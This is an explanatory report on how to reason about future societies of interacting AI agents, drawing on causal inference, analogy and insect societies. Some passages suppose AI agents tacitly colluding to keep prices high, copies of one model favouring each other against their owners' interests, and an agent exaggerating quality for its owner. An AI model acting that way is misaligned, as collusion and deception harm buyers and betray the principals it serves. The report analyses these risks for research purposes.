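# Societies of non-human agents: what can be known without a precedent or a control group

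## What is a society of non-human agents, and why is there no experience of one?

An agent is anything that takes in information, chooses actions and pursues goals. People and dogs are agents and, on a generous reading, so are companies. In computing, the word usually means a program. An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and can plan, use tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and act without a person approving each step. A language model is a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, reserves "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but notes that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. It uses "principal" for the person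 or organisation that an agent acts for.

An agent society is a large, lasting population of agents that deal mostly with one another and whose dealings have consequences. For example, shopping agents for millions of households might haggle with shops' agents, which hire other agents to arrange delivery. This could go on for years while the households see little more than the monthly bill. Nobody has yet lived alongside a mature society of this kind.

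We would normally use a precedent or a control group to learn how such a society would affect prices or the people who depend on it. A precedent is an earlier case similar enough, in the features that drive the outcome, to support a prediction. A control group is a set of comparable units that do not get the treatment (the cause under study, such as a new rule or technology), so it shows what would have happened without it. Agent societies have no obvious precedent, which makes it hard to predict what will happen, and no obvious control group, which makes it hard to explain afterwards why it did.

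### Why a control group matters

The standard account of the difficulty comes from the statistician Paul Holland. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts from units, the things on which a cause can act: a patient, a household, a plot of land. Each unit u can receive the treatment t or the control c, and some time later a researcher measures a response Y. Before anyone decides which it will be, the unit has two possible responses, Y(u, t) and Y(u, c). The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them:

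Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Only one of the two responses ever happens. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then sits a test. No test can measure the score the same child would have got after a year of the standard programme. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment and would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery. The effect of the surgery on Joyce is 1 − 4 = −3 years, but her doctors see only the four years. The one year she would have lived after surgery is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same unit had one thing been different.

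Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume that the unit behaves the same way whenever a scientist tries it. Most people rely on this assumption when they conclude that a light switch works because the room was dark before they flicked it and bright afterward. The inference is good in a house with sound wiring, but if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, the flick would be very weak evidence that the switch works.

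The other way, which Holland calls the statistical solution, gives up on the single unit and goes after an average. Treat some units, leave others alone, and subtract:

average effect = average of Y(u, t) − average of Y(u, c)

We still see only one of each unit's two responses, but we can estimate the average response with treatment from the treated units and the average without it from the control group. Suppose 500 patients have the surgery and live 3.1 years on average, while 500 similar patients go without and live 2.6. The estimated gain is half a year, even though the surgery would have shortened Joyce's life by three years. The method works if the two groups were alike to begin with, which is why researchers like to assign patients at random.

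If the unit is a whole agent society, there is only one, so either the treated or the untreated average has no data. Using individual agents as the units would provide plenty of them, but they deal with one another, so what happens to a treated agent soon changes what happens to an untreated one. The light-switch method, which compares the same unit before and after treatment, also looks unsafe because developers keep replacing the models on which the agents run, so the population changes from month to month even without treatment.

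Holland adds that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. The question of what agent societies do to prices therefore has no answer until someone names the alternative. It could be a market of human buyers and sellers, a market in which every buyer has an AI assistant that gives advice but never buys anything, or the same population of agents under different rules. Each alternative poses a separate question with its own control group, and the answers may well point in opposite directions. If agents spread as widely as their makers hope, it could also become hard to find a market of unassisted people, which is probably the comparison most members of the public have in mind.

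### What would count as a precedent

A good precedent would partly make up for the lack of a control group. If a dozen agent societies had already come and gone, some with a given rule and some without it, they would serve as rough controls for the next one. An earlier case would have to meet four conditions to serve as a control.

- Its members have general competence and language. An agent that can do only one thing cannot leave the game it was built to play. One that can read, write and reason about new situations can bargain, make promises, break them, and propose rules that nobody gave it.
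- Its members are not human. Nearly everything that anyone knows about societies of talkers and planners comes from people, who have bodies, childhoods and one life each. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, lists some ways in which AI agents differ: a developer can copy them, modify them, simulate them, inspect them and delete them.
- They deal mostly with one another. A person who reads every message before it goes out acts as a brake, and a system with that brake on is weak evidence about the same system without it.
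- Their dealings have lasting consequences at scale. A few agents that chat for an afternoon leave nothing behind for later agents to build on or fight over.

An ant colony has non-human members that deal with one another for years, but no ant has language or general competence. A company's members have both, but they are all human. A stock exchange does not qualify either, because its trading programs have narrow abilities and the traders with broad ones are human.

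Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, started from a different question, when a population of AI agents counts as a society, and reached a similar list. They proposed four properties: each agent pursues its own objective or its user's, all of them live under shared rules, each makes its own decisions, and enough of them interact for long enough to produce patterns that no single member explains. They say nobody has yet achieved a valid AI agent society by that standard, and they describe four cases that fall short. A software team of one planning agent, one executing agent and one reviewing agent has a single goal. A commercial chatbot may serve billions of people, but its copies form no lasting relationships with one another. Two or three agents that negotiate a price are too few. Programs that trade on exchanges carry out strategies that firms wrote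 in advance, so Lee and colleagues would call the exchange a society of firms.

Lee and colleagues require a society to have a shared protocol and a means of settling disputes, which seems too strict for this report. It would exclude a mass of independent agents on the open internet, which have neither. Such a mass may not be a society in the sense of Hobbes or Rousseau, whose tradition Lee and colleagues draw on, but it could still move a lot of money and do a lot of damage. Anyone worried about consequences has at least as much reason to want a precedent for ungoverned agents as for governed ones.

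The four conditions are an informed guess, because a precedent must match in the features that drive the outcome and nobody knows for certain which features those are. Without the condition "not human", all of recorded history could count as evidence, and without "general competence and language", so could ants and several decades of trading software. Anyone who proposes an analogy therefore needs to argue that the condition it fails does not matter for the question at hand, and sometimes that argument will be a good one.

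### Why the experience is missing

There is no experience of such a society largely because the technology is new. Programs with general competence in language became practical only in the 2020s, and large groups of them are more recent still. *Superminds Test* (2026) lists a simulated town of 25 agents in 2023, a project with hundreds of agents in 2024, and then Moltbook, a message board for AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls Moltbook the largest lasting AI-only social platform to date.

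The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that agents still deal mainly with humans, one at a time, and are only beginning to work with each other. Schmidt Sciences describes most present cases of agents working together as teams run by a single principal. Such a team is closer to one firm's back office than to a society, because the principal can change its instructions or shut it down, and no one has that power over agents that belong to thousands of unrelated owners.

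Researchers' habits explain the rest. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, and that the vast majority of work on AI safety has dealt with a single system, often with a single human. They knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems. They gave two reasons for this focus. Real groups of advanced agents were rare at the time, or worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, and the problem of making even one agent safe was (and is) far from solved.

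A small experiment in the same survey shows that agents that are each competent alone can fail together, which testing them one at a time can miss. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, and trained them further on what to do when an emergency vehicle comes up behind. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described the road scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5 per cent) before the extra training and in 31 of 40 (77.5 per cent) after it. Each driver had learned a sensible rule, and testing either one alone against its own country's rules would have given no reason to flag it. The experimenters deliberately created the clash, so the 77.5 per cent failure rate doesn't indicate how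 often agents will clash in practice.

Some of this picture is already out of date. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which introduced the survey, said that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged. By October 2026, Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reported that OpenAI sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other, and encourages them to reach goals together. This changes how developers work, but the agents are practising with peers, and the article raises the question of what will happen when agents trained to cooperate meet agents that are not their peers.

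Funding has also come late. In June 2026 five organisations announced a call for research on how large populations of AI agents behave as a group, with up to $10 million in grants. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) names the partners as Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British public funder), with support from Google.org. It calls the subject "a new area of research" and says that tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in group behaviour are lacking. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, grants run for one or two years and come in two sizes, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million. The full $10 million would cover ten of the largest grants. The foundation promised decisions for autumn 2026.

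The funders' requests reveal more about the state of the field than the amount of money does, because a mature science would have settled at least some of these problems long ago. First on their list are testbeds, artificial environments in which researchers can watch many agents interact. Schmidt Sciences says that without realistic and reproducible testbeds, progress on everything else is hard to evaluate or compare. Applicants should also work out when a conclusion from a simulation deserves trust in the real world. Proposals that rest on simple games alone are not eligible unless they include a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents.

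Funders have a reason to call their field new, but the funding call partly undercuts that claim by tracing its ideas through four decades of work to Marvin Minsky in 1986. People have theorized about many interacting agents for decades, but they have only recently been able to observe agents that can talk and plan.

### How new is it really?

Hammond and colleagues expect "multi-agent systems of unprecedented complexity" and describe the risks as distinct from those of single agents or less advanced technologies. Some people who take these risks very seriously reply that most of what could go wrong among many AI agents has already gone wrong among many humans. Rivals have fought wars that both sides would have preferred to avoid, fleets have overfished the sea, and sellers have rigged prices. On this view, AI makes such problems faster or worse and leaves people overseeing a smaller share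 of them, but it does not create new kinds of problems. If this is right, it mostly helps researchers, because problems with a long record are more likely to be real and come with data. It also slightly weakens the claim that nobody has ever studied these problems.

Experts are divided along this line. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 specialists, quotes one who regards multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Another expects people to lose track of millions of autonomous agents whose collective behaviour nobody foresaw or intended.

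The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are largely about different things. The claim of novelty is about the system, including the number of agents, their speed, their abilities and the connections among them, while the claim of precedent is about the mechanisms at work inside it. Hammond and colleagues grant most of the second claim. They list seven factors that can lead to failure, among them private information, feedback loops and the difficulty of making a promise believable, and they say these "are not specific to AI systems". Several of their examples involve no language models, such as the rise in German petrol prices caused by pricing software. But they maintain that the same factor will show itself differently among AI agents and may need a different remedy.

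Price-fixing illustrates the distinction. Two shops that watch each other's prices can both keep them high without communicating, and shopkeepers understood this long before computers. If thousands of shops left their pricing to copies of one model, the mechanism would be the same. But Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, and no cartel in history has had members that were copies of each other. A regulator can learn from that history what to look for, but not how many sellers can now sustain such an arrangement or how quickly it forms.

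The remaining disagreement is about how far existing knowledge of a mechanism can be extended. If the harm grows steadily with the number and speed of the agents, researchers can extrapolate from the human record, with wide margins of error. If a population starts to behave differently past some threshold, evidence from below that threshold may mislead, however much of it there is. Hammond and colleagues include such abrupt shifts among the dangers they list, and Google DeepMind also expects that new collective behaviour can appear suddenly. These are expectations, and it is still unknown whether AI agents have any thresholds that matter, or where those thresholds are.

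The ability to copy and inspect AI agents seems a stronger reason to call their societies new than complexity, since human economies are complex too. A person cannot make ten thousand duplicates of herself before a negotiation, or let the other side read her mind to prove that she means to keep her word, and institutions from elections to contract law assume that no one can. An AI agent's principal may already be able to copy the agent, and may soon be able to let others check its intentions to some extent. Where an outcome depends on copying or inspection, the human record is likely to be a poor guide, even if everything else looks familiar.

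## When can an analogy stand in for experience?

Without a precedent, anyone who forecasts how an agent society will behave has to reason from something else, such as an ant colony, a company or a crowd of trading programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of such an argument. The source (the case we know) resembles the target (the case in question) in certain respects. The source has a further feature, so the target also has that feature, or something like it.

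Good and bad arguments from analogy can have the same form. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms when he noticed that meperidine made mice curl their tails into an S. Only morphine, which has a similar chemical structure, had ever done that. He guessed that meperidine would also kill pain, and tests on animals and then people proved him right. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants too. Nobody has found any, although Reid listed more likenesses than Schaumann had.

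The number of likenesses is a poor measure of an analogy's strength. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, the chance that they share any further property is 0.9. But nobody can say what counts as one property, and the person making the argument usually draws up the list. Some likenesses are also irrelevant. "Has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines, but nobody expects lines of one length to gather in groups because swans of one colour do.

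### What makes an analogy good

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables, with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row is a known likeness, a known difference, or an unknown, meaning a feature of the source that nobody has yet looked for in the target. The predicted feature is always one of the unknowns. Hesse required that the known likenesses be causally connected to the predicted feature in the source. She also rejected any analogy whose target was known to lack something essential to the source.

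Early nineteenth-century physicists had an analogy that looked good by these standards. Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid flows from high pressure to low, so they took heat to be a substance that nothing could create or destroy. By the middle of the century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work convert into each other. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so the analogy failed under Hesse's rule. The rule gives the right verdict, but only after an experiment has moved conservation from the unknowns to the known differences. For agent societies, the unknowns are by far the longest part of the table.

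Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks Hesse was on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so he correctly predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed metal, but they reliably occurred together in the laboratory.

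Bartha asks for a clear link in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature. This link can be causal or a strong correlation. He also asks that no known difference stop the same link from holding in the target. Which differences matter depends on the link, so nobody can judge an analogy before knowing what it is supposed to predict.

How a similarity is linked to the outcome matters more than overall resemblance. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, for example, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold works against life, so ancient Mars is more likely to have had life, even though it resembled Antarctica less. Likewise, finding another similarity between AI agents and people strengthens a forecast drawn from human society only if that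 similarity helps to produce the outcome.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that a particular fact about both cases justifies each inference, and he calls this the fact of analogy. His best example is Galileo, who in 1610 saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. The points grew and then merged with the bright part, as sunlit peaks do on Earth at dawn. Galileo concluded that the moon had mountains and worked out that the tallest was about four miles high.

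The inference rests on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both the Earth and the moon, so the comparison with the Earth is hardly necessary. Norton points out that a head turning in a lantern-lit room, with the tip of the nose catching the light first, would have served as well. An argument that the moon's sea-like depressions hold water would rely on the same similarity between the Earth and the moon, but its conclusion is false.

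On this view, the way to improve an analogy is to go and measure something. Gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to friction with the walls, and it loses heat to them as well if they are cooler. Engineers use an analogy named after Osborne Reynolds, which holds that the same mechanism carries away both. If f measures the friction and St measures the transfer of heat, the analogy comes down to an equation:

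f / 8 = St

Friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard, so an equation that predicts heat transfer from friction saves a lot of work where it holds. Experiments showed that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but wrong for liquids in turbulent flow and for any fluid in smooth flow. Nobody could have found those limits by listing similarities between friction and heat transfer.

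Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agreed that the search for a universal rule should stop, but argued that Norton's account suits only some analogies. It works when the shared fact is plain, as with shadows, but helps little when that fact is in doubt, as it mostly is for agent societies. If we already knew that bargaining works the same way among AI agents as among people, we would hardly need the analogy. The two accounts seem most useful in sequence. Bartha's conditions can show whether an analogy deserves investigation, and the investigation should then look for Norton's fact of analogy.

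### Which track record applies

An analogy that deserves investigation does not yet provide a probability. To get one, forecasters usually look up how often the result has occurred in similar cases, but this raises the reference class problem. A new case belongs to many classes with different track records, and the records do not show which class to use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every interpretation of probability faces this difficulty. Calling the forecast a personal degree of belief therefore does not avoid it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point, that the hard part is working out which facts about the world ought to constrain that belief.

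Suppose a city lets households' AI agents trade electricity, and an official wants to know how likely the sellers' agents are to rig the price within a year. Suppose also that sellers have rigged prices in 5 per cent of new electricity markets, 25 per cent of markets where software sets the prices, and 60 per cent of markets with very few independent sellers. The city's scheme belongs to all three classes, since two companies supply nearly all the agents. Even if each figure is accurate, the official still doesn't know how likely rigging is. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class that fits, but here that class is cities where AI agents trade household electricity, and there are no earlier examples.

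*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, such as insurers, but cannot solve it for an individual case. On that argument, they cannot solve it for a forecast about the first large agent society, which is an individual case.

If we knew what determines the outcome, we would know which reference class to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a used car. If its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what a particular buyer will pay, the right class is the cars that match it on all six, and the forecaster can ignore everything else. Nobody has such a list for agent societies, and the four conditions for a precedent are only a guess at one.

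### Why people choose poor analogies

Political leaders often have to reason from past cases in a hurry, and scholars who have studied the results are mostly critical. On 21 July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to decide whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. One of them, George Ball, argued against it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, answered by citing the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia: "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" Written out in full, his argument was that Western indolence at Munich led to a world war, so indolence in Vietnam would lead to another. That argument needs the two cases to be alike, but Lodge's remark gave no reason to think that North Vietnam had anything like Hitler's aims or means.

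In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) uses interviews with officials and declassified documents to argue that three analogies can account for America's choices in Vietnam: Munich, the Korean War, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, draws on Khong's work to describe two shortcuts leaders use to select analogies. They pick a case that looks like the present one on the surface or one that comes easily to mind, and neither shortcut has much to do with whether the same causes are at work.

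Leaders may decide first and find the analogy afterwards. Open Forum's *History rhymes* suggests that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already. If so, better analogies would change few decisions. But Khong argues that leaders use analogies to make sense of a situation as well as to justify a policy, and he draws on records of private discussions, which are better evidence for this than speeches would be. Both accounts could easily be true of the same meeting.

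The outbreak of the Korean War shows how hard it can be to separate them. In 1949 the American military chiefs had judged Korea to be of little strategic value, but when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Harry Truman sent troops. The New York Review of Books reports that he was preoccupied with the 1930s, when dictators had gone unchallenged. It also mentions his falling poll ratings and his fear that Europeans would lose heart if America did nothing. *Thinking in Time* (Neustadt and May, 1986), a handbook on the use of history in government, classes analogies by their allure and calls this one "irresistible". Everyone saw the 1930s happening again and agreed on the lesson.

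According to a review in Small Wars Journal, Neustadt and May advise officials to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and then to list likenesses and differences before drawing any lesson. In June 1950 Truman's advisers knew that North Korean troops had crossed the border. They presumed that the invasion was the start of a campaign of conquest like Hitler's, and a list would have shown them that this was a presumption.

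Leaders sometimes choose analogies well. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy thought of 1914, when European powers had blundered into war, and worried that an air strike would look like Pearl Harbor in reverse. He chose a naval blockade. Khong treats this as an exception, but nobody seems to have counted good and bad analogies across a fair sample of decisions, and historians write more about disasters. A better reason for caution than the number of failures is that people tend to use analogies that come to mind easily. Ant swarms and stock-market crashes are easy to picture, so they are likely to come up in discussions of AI agents whether or not they fit.

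### Putting a number on it

A forecaster can make the weight of an analogy explicit with three numbers. Let s be how often the result occurs in the source cases, b how often we would expect it in the target without the analogy, and m the chance that the mechanism carries over from source to target. Then:

forecast = m × s + (1 − m) × b

In an invented example, the result occurs in 80 per cent of source cases, we would expect it 20 per cent of the time without the analogy, and the mechanism has a 30 per cent chance (m) of carrying over. The forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, or 38 per cent. If we vary only m, the forecast ranges from 20 per cent when m is 0 to 80 per cent when m is 1.

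| Chance that the mechanism carries over | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 80% |

Two experts could agree on every fact about the source and still forecast 26 per cent and 62 per cent, because one puts m, the probability that the analogy holds, at 10 per cent and the other at 70. More research on the source would do little to bring them together. With m at 30 per cent, learning that the result occurs in 90 per cent of source cases rather than 80 would raise the forecast only from 38 per cent to 41. Raising b, the probability we would assign without the analogy, from 20 to 30 per cent would raise the forecast from 38 to 45. When an analogy is weak, the forecast depends mostly on b, and estimating b raises its own reference class problem.

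The formula also assumes that the mechanism carries over completely or not at all, which is rarely true. It might carry over in part, or the target might contain something that pushes the rate below 20 per cent. And m is a judgement, because nobody records how often mechanisms carry over from human or animal societies to artificial ones.

### A test for any analogy

Four steps help make an analogy more reliable. The example here uses two shops that keep their prices high without communicating to suggest what sellers' AI agents might do.

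1. **Name the mechanism.** State what produces the result in the source, in terms that someone could show to be false. Each shop knows that the other will match any price cut by the afternoon, so a cut wins no customers. "Markets tend towards collusion" names no mechanism.
2. **Check that its conditions hold in the target.** The agents must be able to see one another's prices, respond quickly, and expect to compete again tomorrow. A researcher can check all of this in a given market. If nobody has checked, m should stay low.
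3. **Look for a difference that would block it.** Buyers' agents might ask every seller for a private quote. A seller that cannot see a rival's price cut cannot match it, and the arrangement may fall apart however similar the two markets are in other ways.
4. **Seek a second source that differs in other ways.** If petrol stations that leave their pricing to simple software show the same pattern as the shops, it probably doesn't depend on the psychology of shopkeepers, and m should go up. Ten more streets of ordinary shops would add much less, because whatever made the analogy fail for one street would probably make it fail for the rest.

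## What can animal societies tell us?

Some bees have lived in societies for 20 to 40 million years, and biologists have watched one chimpanzee community for more than fifty years. Animal societies are the only large non-human societies with such a long record. Taken as a whole, an animal society is a poor precedent for an agent society, but some of its mechanisms are simple enough that they might also work among programs.

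### Why insects help their relatives

Most worker honeybees have no young of their own and help to raise the queen's. Natural selection ought to remove genes for such behaviour, because their carriers leave fewer offspring. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton pointed out that a helper's relatives are likely to carry the same genes, so a gene for helping can spread through them. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* gives the condition, which biologists call Hamilton's rule:

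rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene because they are family. For full siblings in most animals r is 0.5, so natural selection favors giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two.

Researchers have measured all three terms in long-tailed tits, small birds that often feed a relative's chicks after their own nest fails. The figures in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* imply that a helper adds about 0.29 to the number of male chicks that survive to breed. The helper's average relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so the benefit, weighted by relatedness, is 0.16 × 0.29, or about 0.047. Helping also lowers the bird's own chance of survival, a loss of about 0.029 in the same units. The benefit exceeds the loss even though the helper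 is often a fairly distant relative.

Ants, bees and wasps can be much more closely related than that. Their males grow from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes, so a father passes the same complete set to every daughter. Two sisters with the same father share all of his half and, on average, half of their mother's:

r = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so two of her workers have about one chance in ten of sharing a father. Their average relatedness is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × ½ = 0.3, which is too low to explain why honeybee workers are among the most self-sacrificing animals known.

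### Policing among relatives

A honeybee worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males, and she is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. If every worker laid eggs, nobody would do the work and the colony would die. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, used Hamilton's rule to calculate where the balance should settle if nobody interfered. For a large colony, their formula simplifies to:

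share of workers that lay eggs = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness among workers | Predicted share of workers laying eggs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% |

In a honeybee colony with a queen, only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of workers lay eggs, because workers find and destroy the eggs that other workers lay. Biologists call this worker policing. When a colony loses its queen, the policing stops and about 40 per cent of the workers lay eggs. Queenless colonies are therefore a rough control group for policing, although losing a queen changes other things too, since the colony is about to die out.

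Other species support the explanation. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that, across ten species, fewer workers lay eggs where policing is more effective. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, larvae grow in sealed cells and the adults cannot use food to control which larvae become queens. Up to 20 per cent become queens, far more than a colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus. Honeybee workers control the food, and only about 0.01 per cent of females become queens.

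Policing also gives workers a reason to evade it. Some Cape honeybees lay eggs that escape destruction, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen who polices them.

Biologists disagree about why some social insects evolved policing, in which workers destroy one another's eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that researchers had paid too much attention to relatedness and too little to the harm workers' egg-laying does to the colony. Ratnieks and Wenseleers replied with a larger sample. Workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14 per cent where the reverse held. But relatedness is not the whole explanation. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes a species whose workers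 destroy one another's eggs in large colonies but not in young ones, although relatedness stays the same. A small trial population of AI agents could likewise mislead researchers if agents start enforcing rules only in larger populations.

Natural selection has had many generations to adjust worker bees' egg-laying, policing and evasion to one another. A developer can change an AI agent's behaviour in an afternoon, so there is little reason to expect a population of agents to be near a similar balance. Worker bees also police a few fixed offences, whereas agents with language could invent new offences and argue about whether they had committed them.

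### Are copies of one model like close kin?

If copies of one AI model were like identical twins, their relatedness (r) would be 1. Hamilton's rule would then favour helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, so an agent would spend £10 of its owner's money to save a copy's owner £11. The formula for egg-laying would give zero, which suggests that perfect copies would have nothing to police.

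Copies count as relatives under some definitions. Ratnieks and Wenseleers allow relatedness to include similar behaviour with a non-genetic cause, such as shared culture. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of Hamilton's rule also covers "greenbeard" genes, which make their carriers recognise and help one another whether or not they are family. Copies that recognised each other's writing style might also help one another.

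But sharing a model with most of the population would not be enough. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common definition that measures relatedness against the population average:

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the chance that the helper and the recipient carry the same version of a gene, and Q̄ is the chance that two members picked at random do. Suppose, by analogy, that half of all agents run on one model and half on another, so Q̄ is 0.5. If agents deal with each other at random, Q is also 0.5 and R is zero. If 80 per cent of their dealings are with agents on the same model, R is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

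Even high relatedness (R) matters only if helping a copy leads to more copies. A bee's help spreads her genes because the colony raises more young. An AI agent's help usually doesn't lead to more copies of the agent, because a developer decides which models to keep and customers decide how many copies to run. If customers found that their agents gave discounts to copies working for someone else, they would probably switch to another model. Helping could spread if a firm bought agents in teams and judged each team on its joint results. The mechanism doesn't depend on living tissue. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that Hamilton's rule always predicted when altruism would evolve among robots under artificial selection.

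The comparison with kin is therefore a weak reason to expect copies to be loyal to one another. Two copies may bargain on behalf of a buyer and a seller, and their owners' opposing interests then put them in conflict, however alike the copies are. Copies do share a set of dispositions, which may help them predict one another and may also lead them to make the same mistakes. This also means that a thousand copies may provide less statistical information than a thousand independent agents.

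### Coordination without a leader

An ant colony can find the shorter of two routes without any ant comparing them. A forager leaves drops of scent as she walks, and other ants follow the scent and add to it. The scent evaporates, so a trail's strength depends on how many ants use it. Ants on the shorter route finish more trips in an hour and keep its scent fresher, which attracts more ants, while the longer trail fades. But *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* reports that ants seem unable to take a short cut once they have established a trail. The few that stumble on a better path cannot lay enough scent to compete, so the colony stays on the longer one.

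Following a trail can also kill ants. Army ants are nearly blind and keep together by scent and touch. If a group loses the main column, the ants at its head may meet the trail of those at its tail and follow it. The group then walks in a circle, called an ant mill. Each lap strengthens the scent, and the ants can go on until most of them die. Each ant is healthy and follows a rule that usually works, so a biologist who examined one alone would find nothing wrong. The two driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle failed because their rules clashed, but the ants in a mill all follow the same rule, so giving all agents one convention would not rule out this kind of failure.

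When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with thousands of bees, and the swarm has to find a home. Thomas Seeley, a biologist who studied these swarms for decades, did much to show how they choose one. Scouts search for holes and return to perform the waggle dance, which tells other bees where a site is. They dance harder for better sites. A scout that meets another dancing for a rival site may give it a stop signal, and a bee that gets several of these signals becomes undecided again. The swarm has decided once a quorum of scouts agrees on one site. The scouts then rouse the other bees and guide them there. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* says that swarms consistently agree on the best site, although most of the bees never visit any site and most scouts visit only one.

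*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes the process with an equation. If xᵢ is the share of bees committed to site i and xᵤ is the undecided share, then:

rate of change of xᵢ = γᵢxᵤ − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

The terms stand, in order, for bees that discover the site themselves, bees that lose interest, bees that follow dances to the site, and bees that abandon it after stop signals from supporters of rival sites. Suppose that 20 per cent of the bees favour each of two sites and 60 per cent are undecided. Suppose also that γ and α are 0.05 an hour and β is 0.5 for both sites, but ρ is 0.6 for the better site and 0.3 for the other. Support for the better site then grows by 0.03 − 0.01 + 0.072 − 0.02 = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points an hour, while support for the other grows by 3.6 points. A difference in how hard the scouts dance is enough to make support for the better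 site grow faster, even if no bee compares the two.

This depends on a common interest that AI agents may not have. The whole swarm will live in the hole it chooses, so no scout gains by praising a bad one. An agent whose owner is selling the hole has a reason to exaggerate its quality. Language allows more elaborate lies than a waggle dance does, and it lets an agent pass on a recommendation it hasn't checked. But an agent that can talk could also tell the others that they are walking in a circle. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

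Another difference is that a developer can copy a trained agent thousands of times overnight, so useful or harmful behavior could spread without the agents learning it from one another. A foraging ant's knowledge of a route is lost when she dies, unless other ants have followed her.

### Cooperation among strangers

Ants can cooperate without knowing one another as individuals. They tell nestmates from outsiders by the mixture of waxy chemicals on their bodies, and in many species neighbouring colonies fight. Argentine ants cooperate on a much larger scale. *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* describes a single colony that stretches along the Mediterranean coast from Italy to Portugal. *Inferring polydomy* reports one possible explanation, that the species lost much of the variety in its recognition chemicals when it reached new regions, so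 strangers smell like nestmates.

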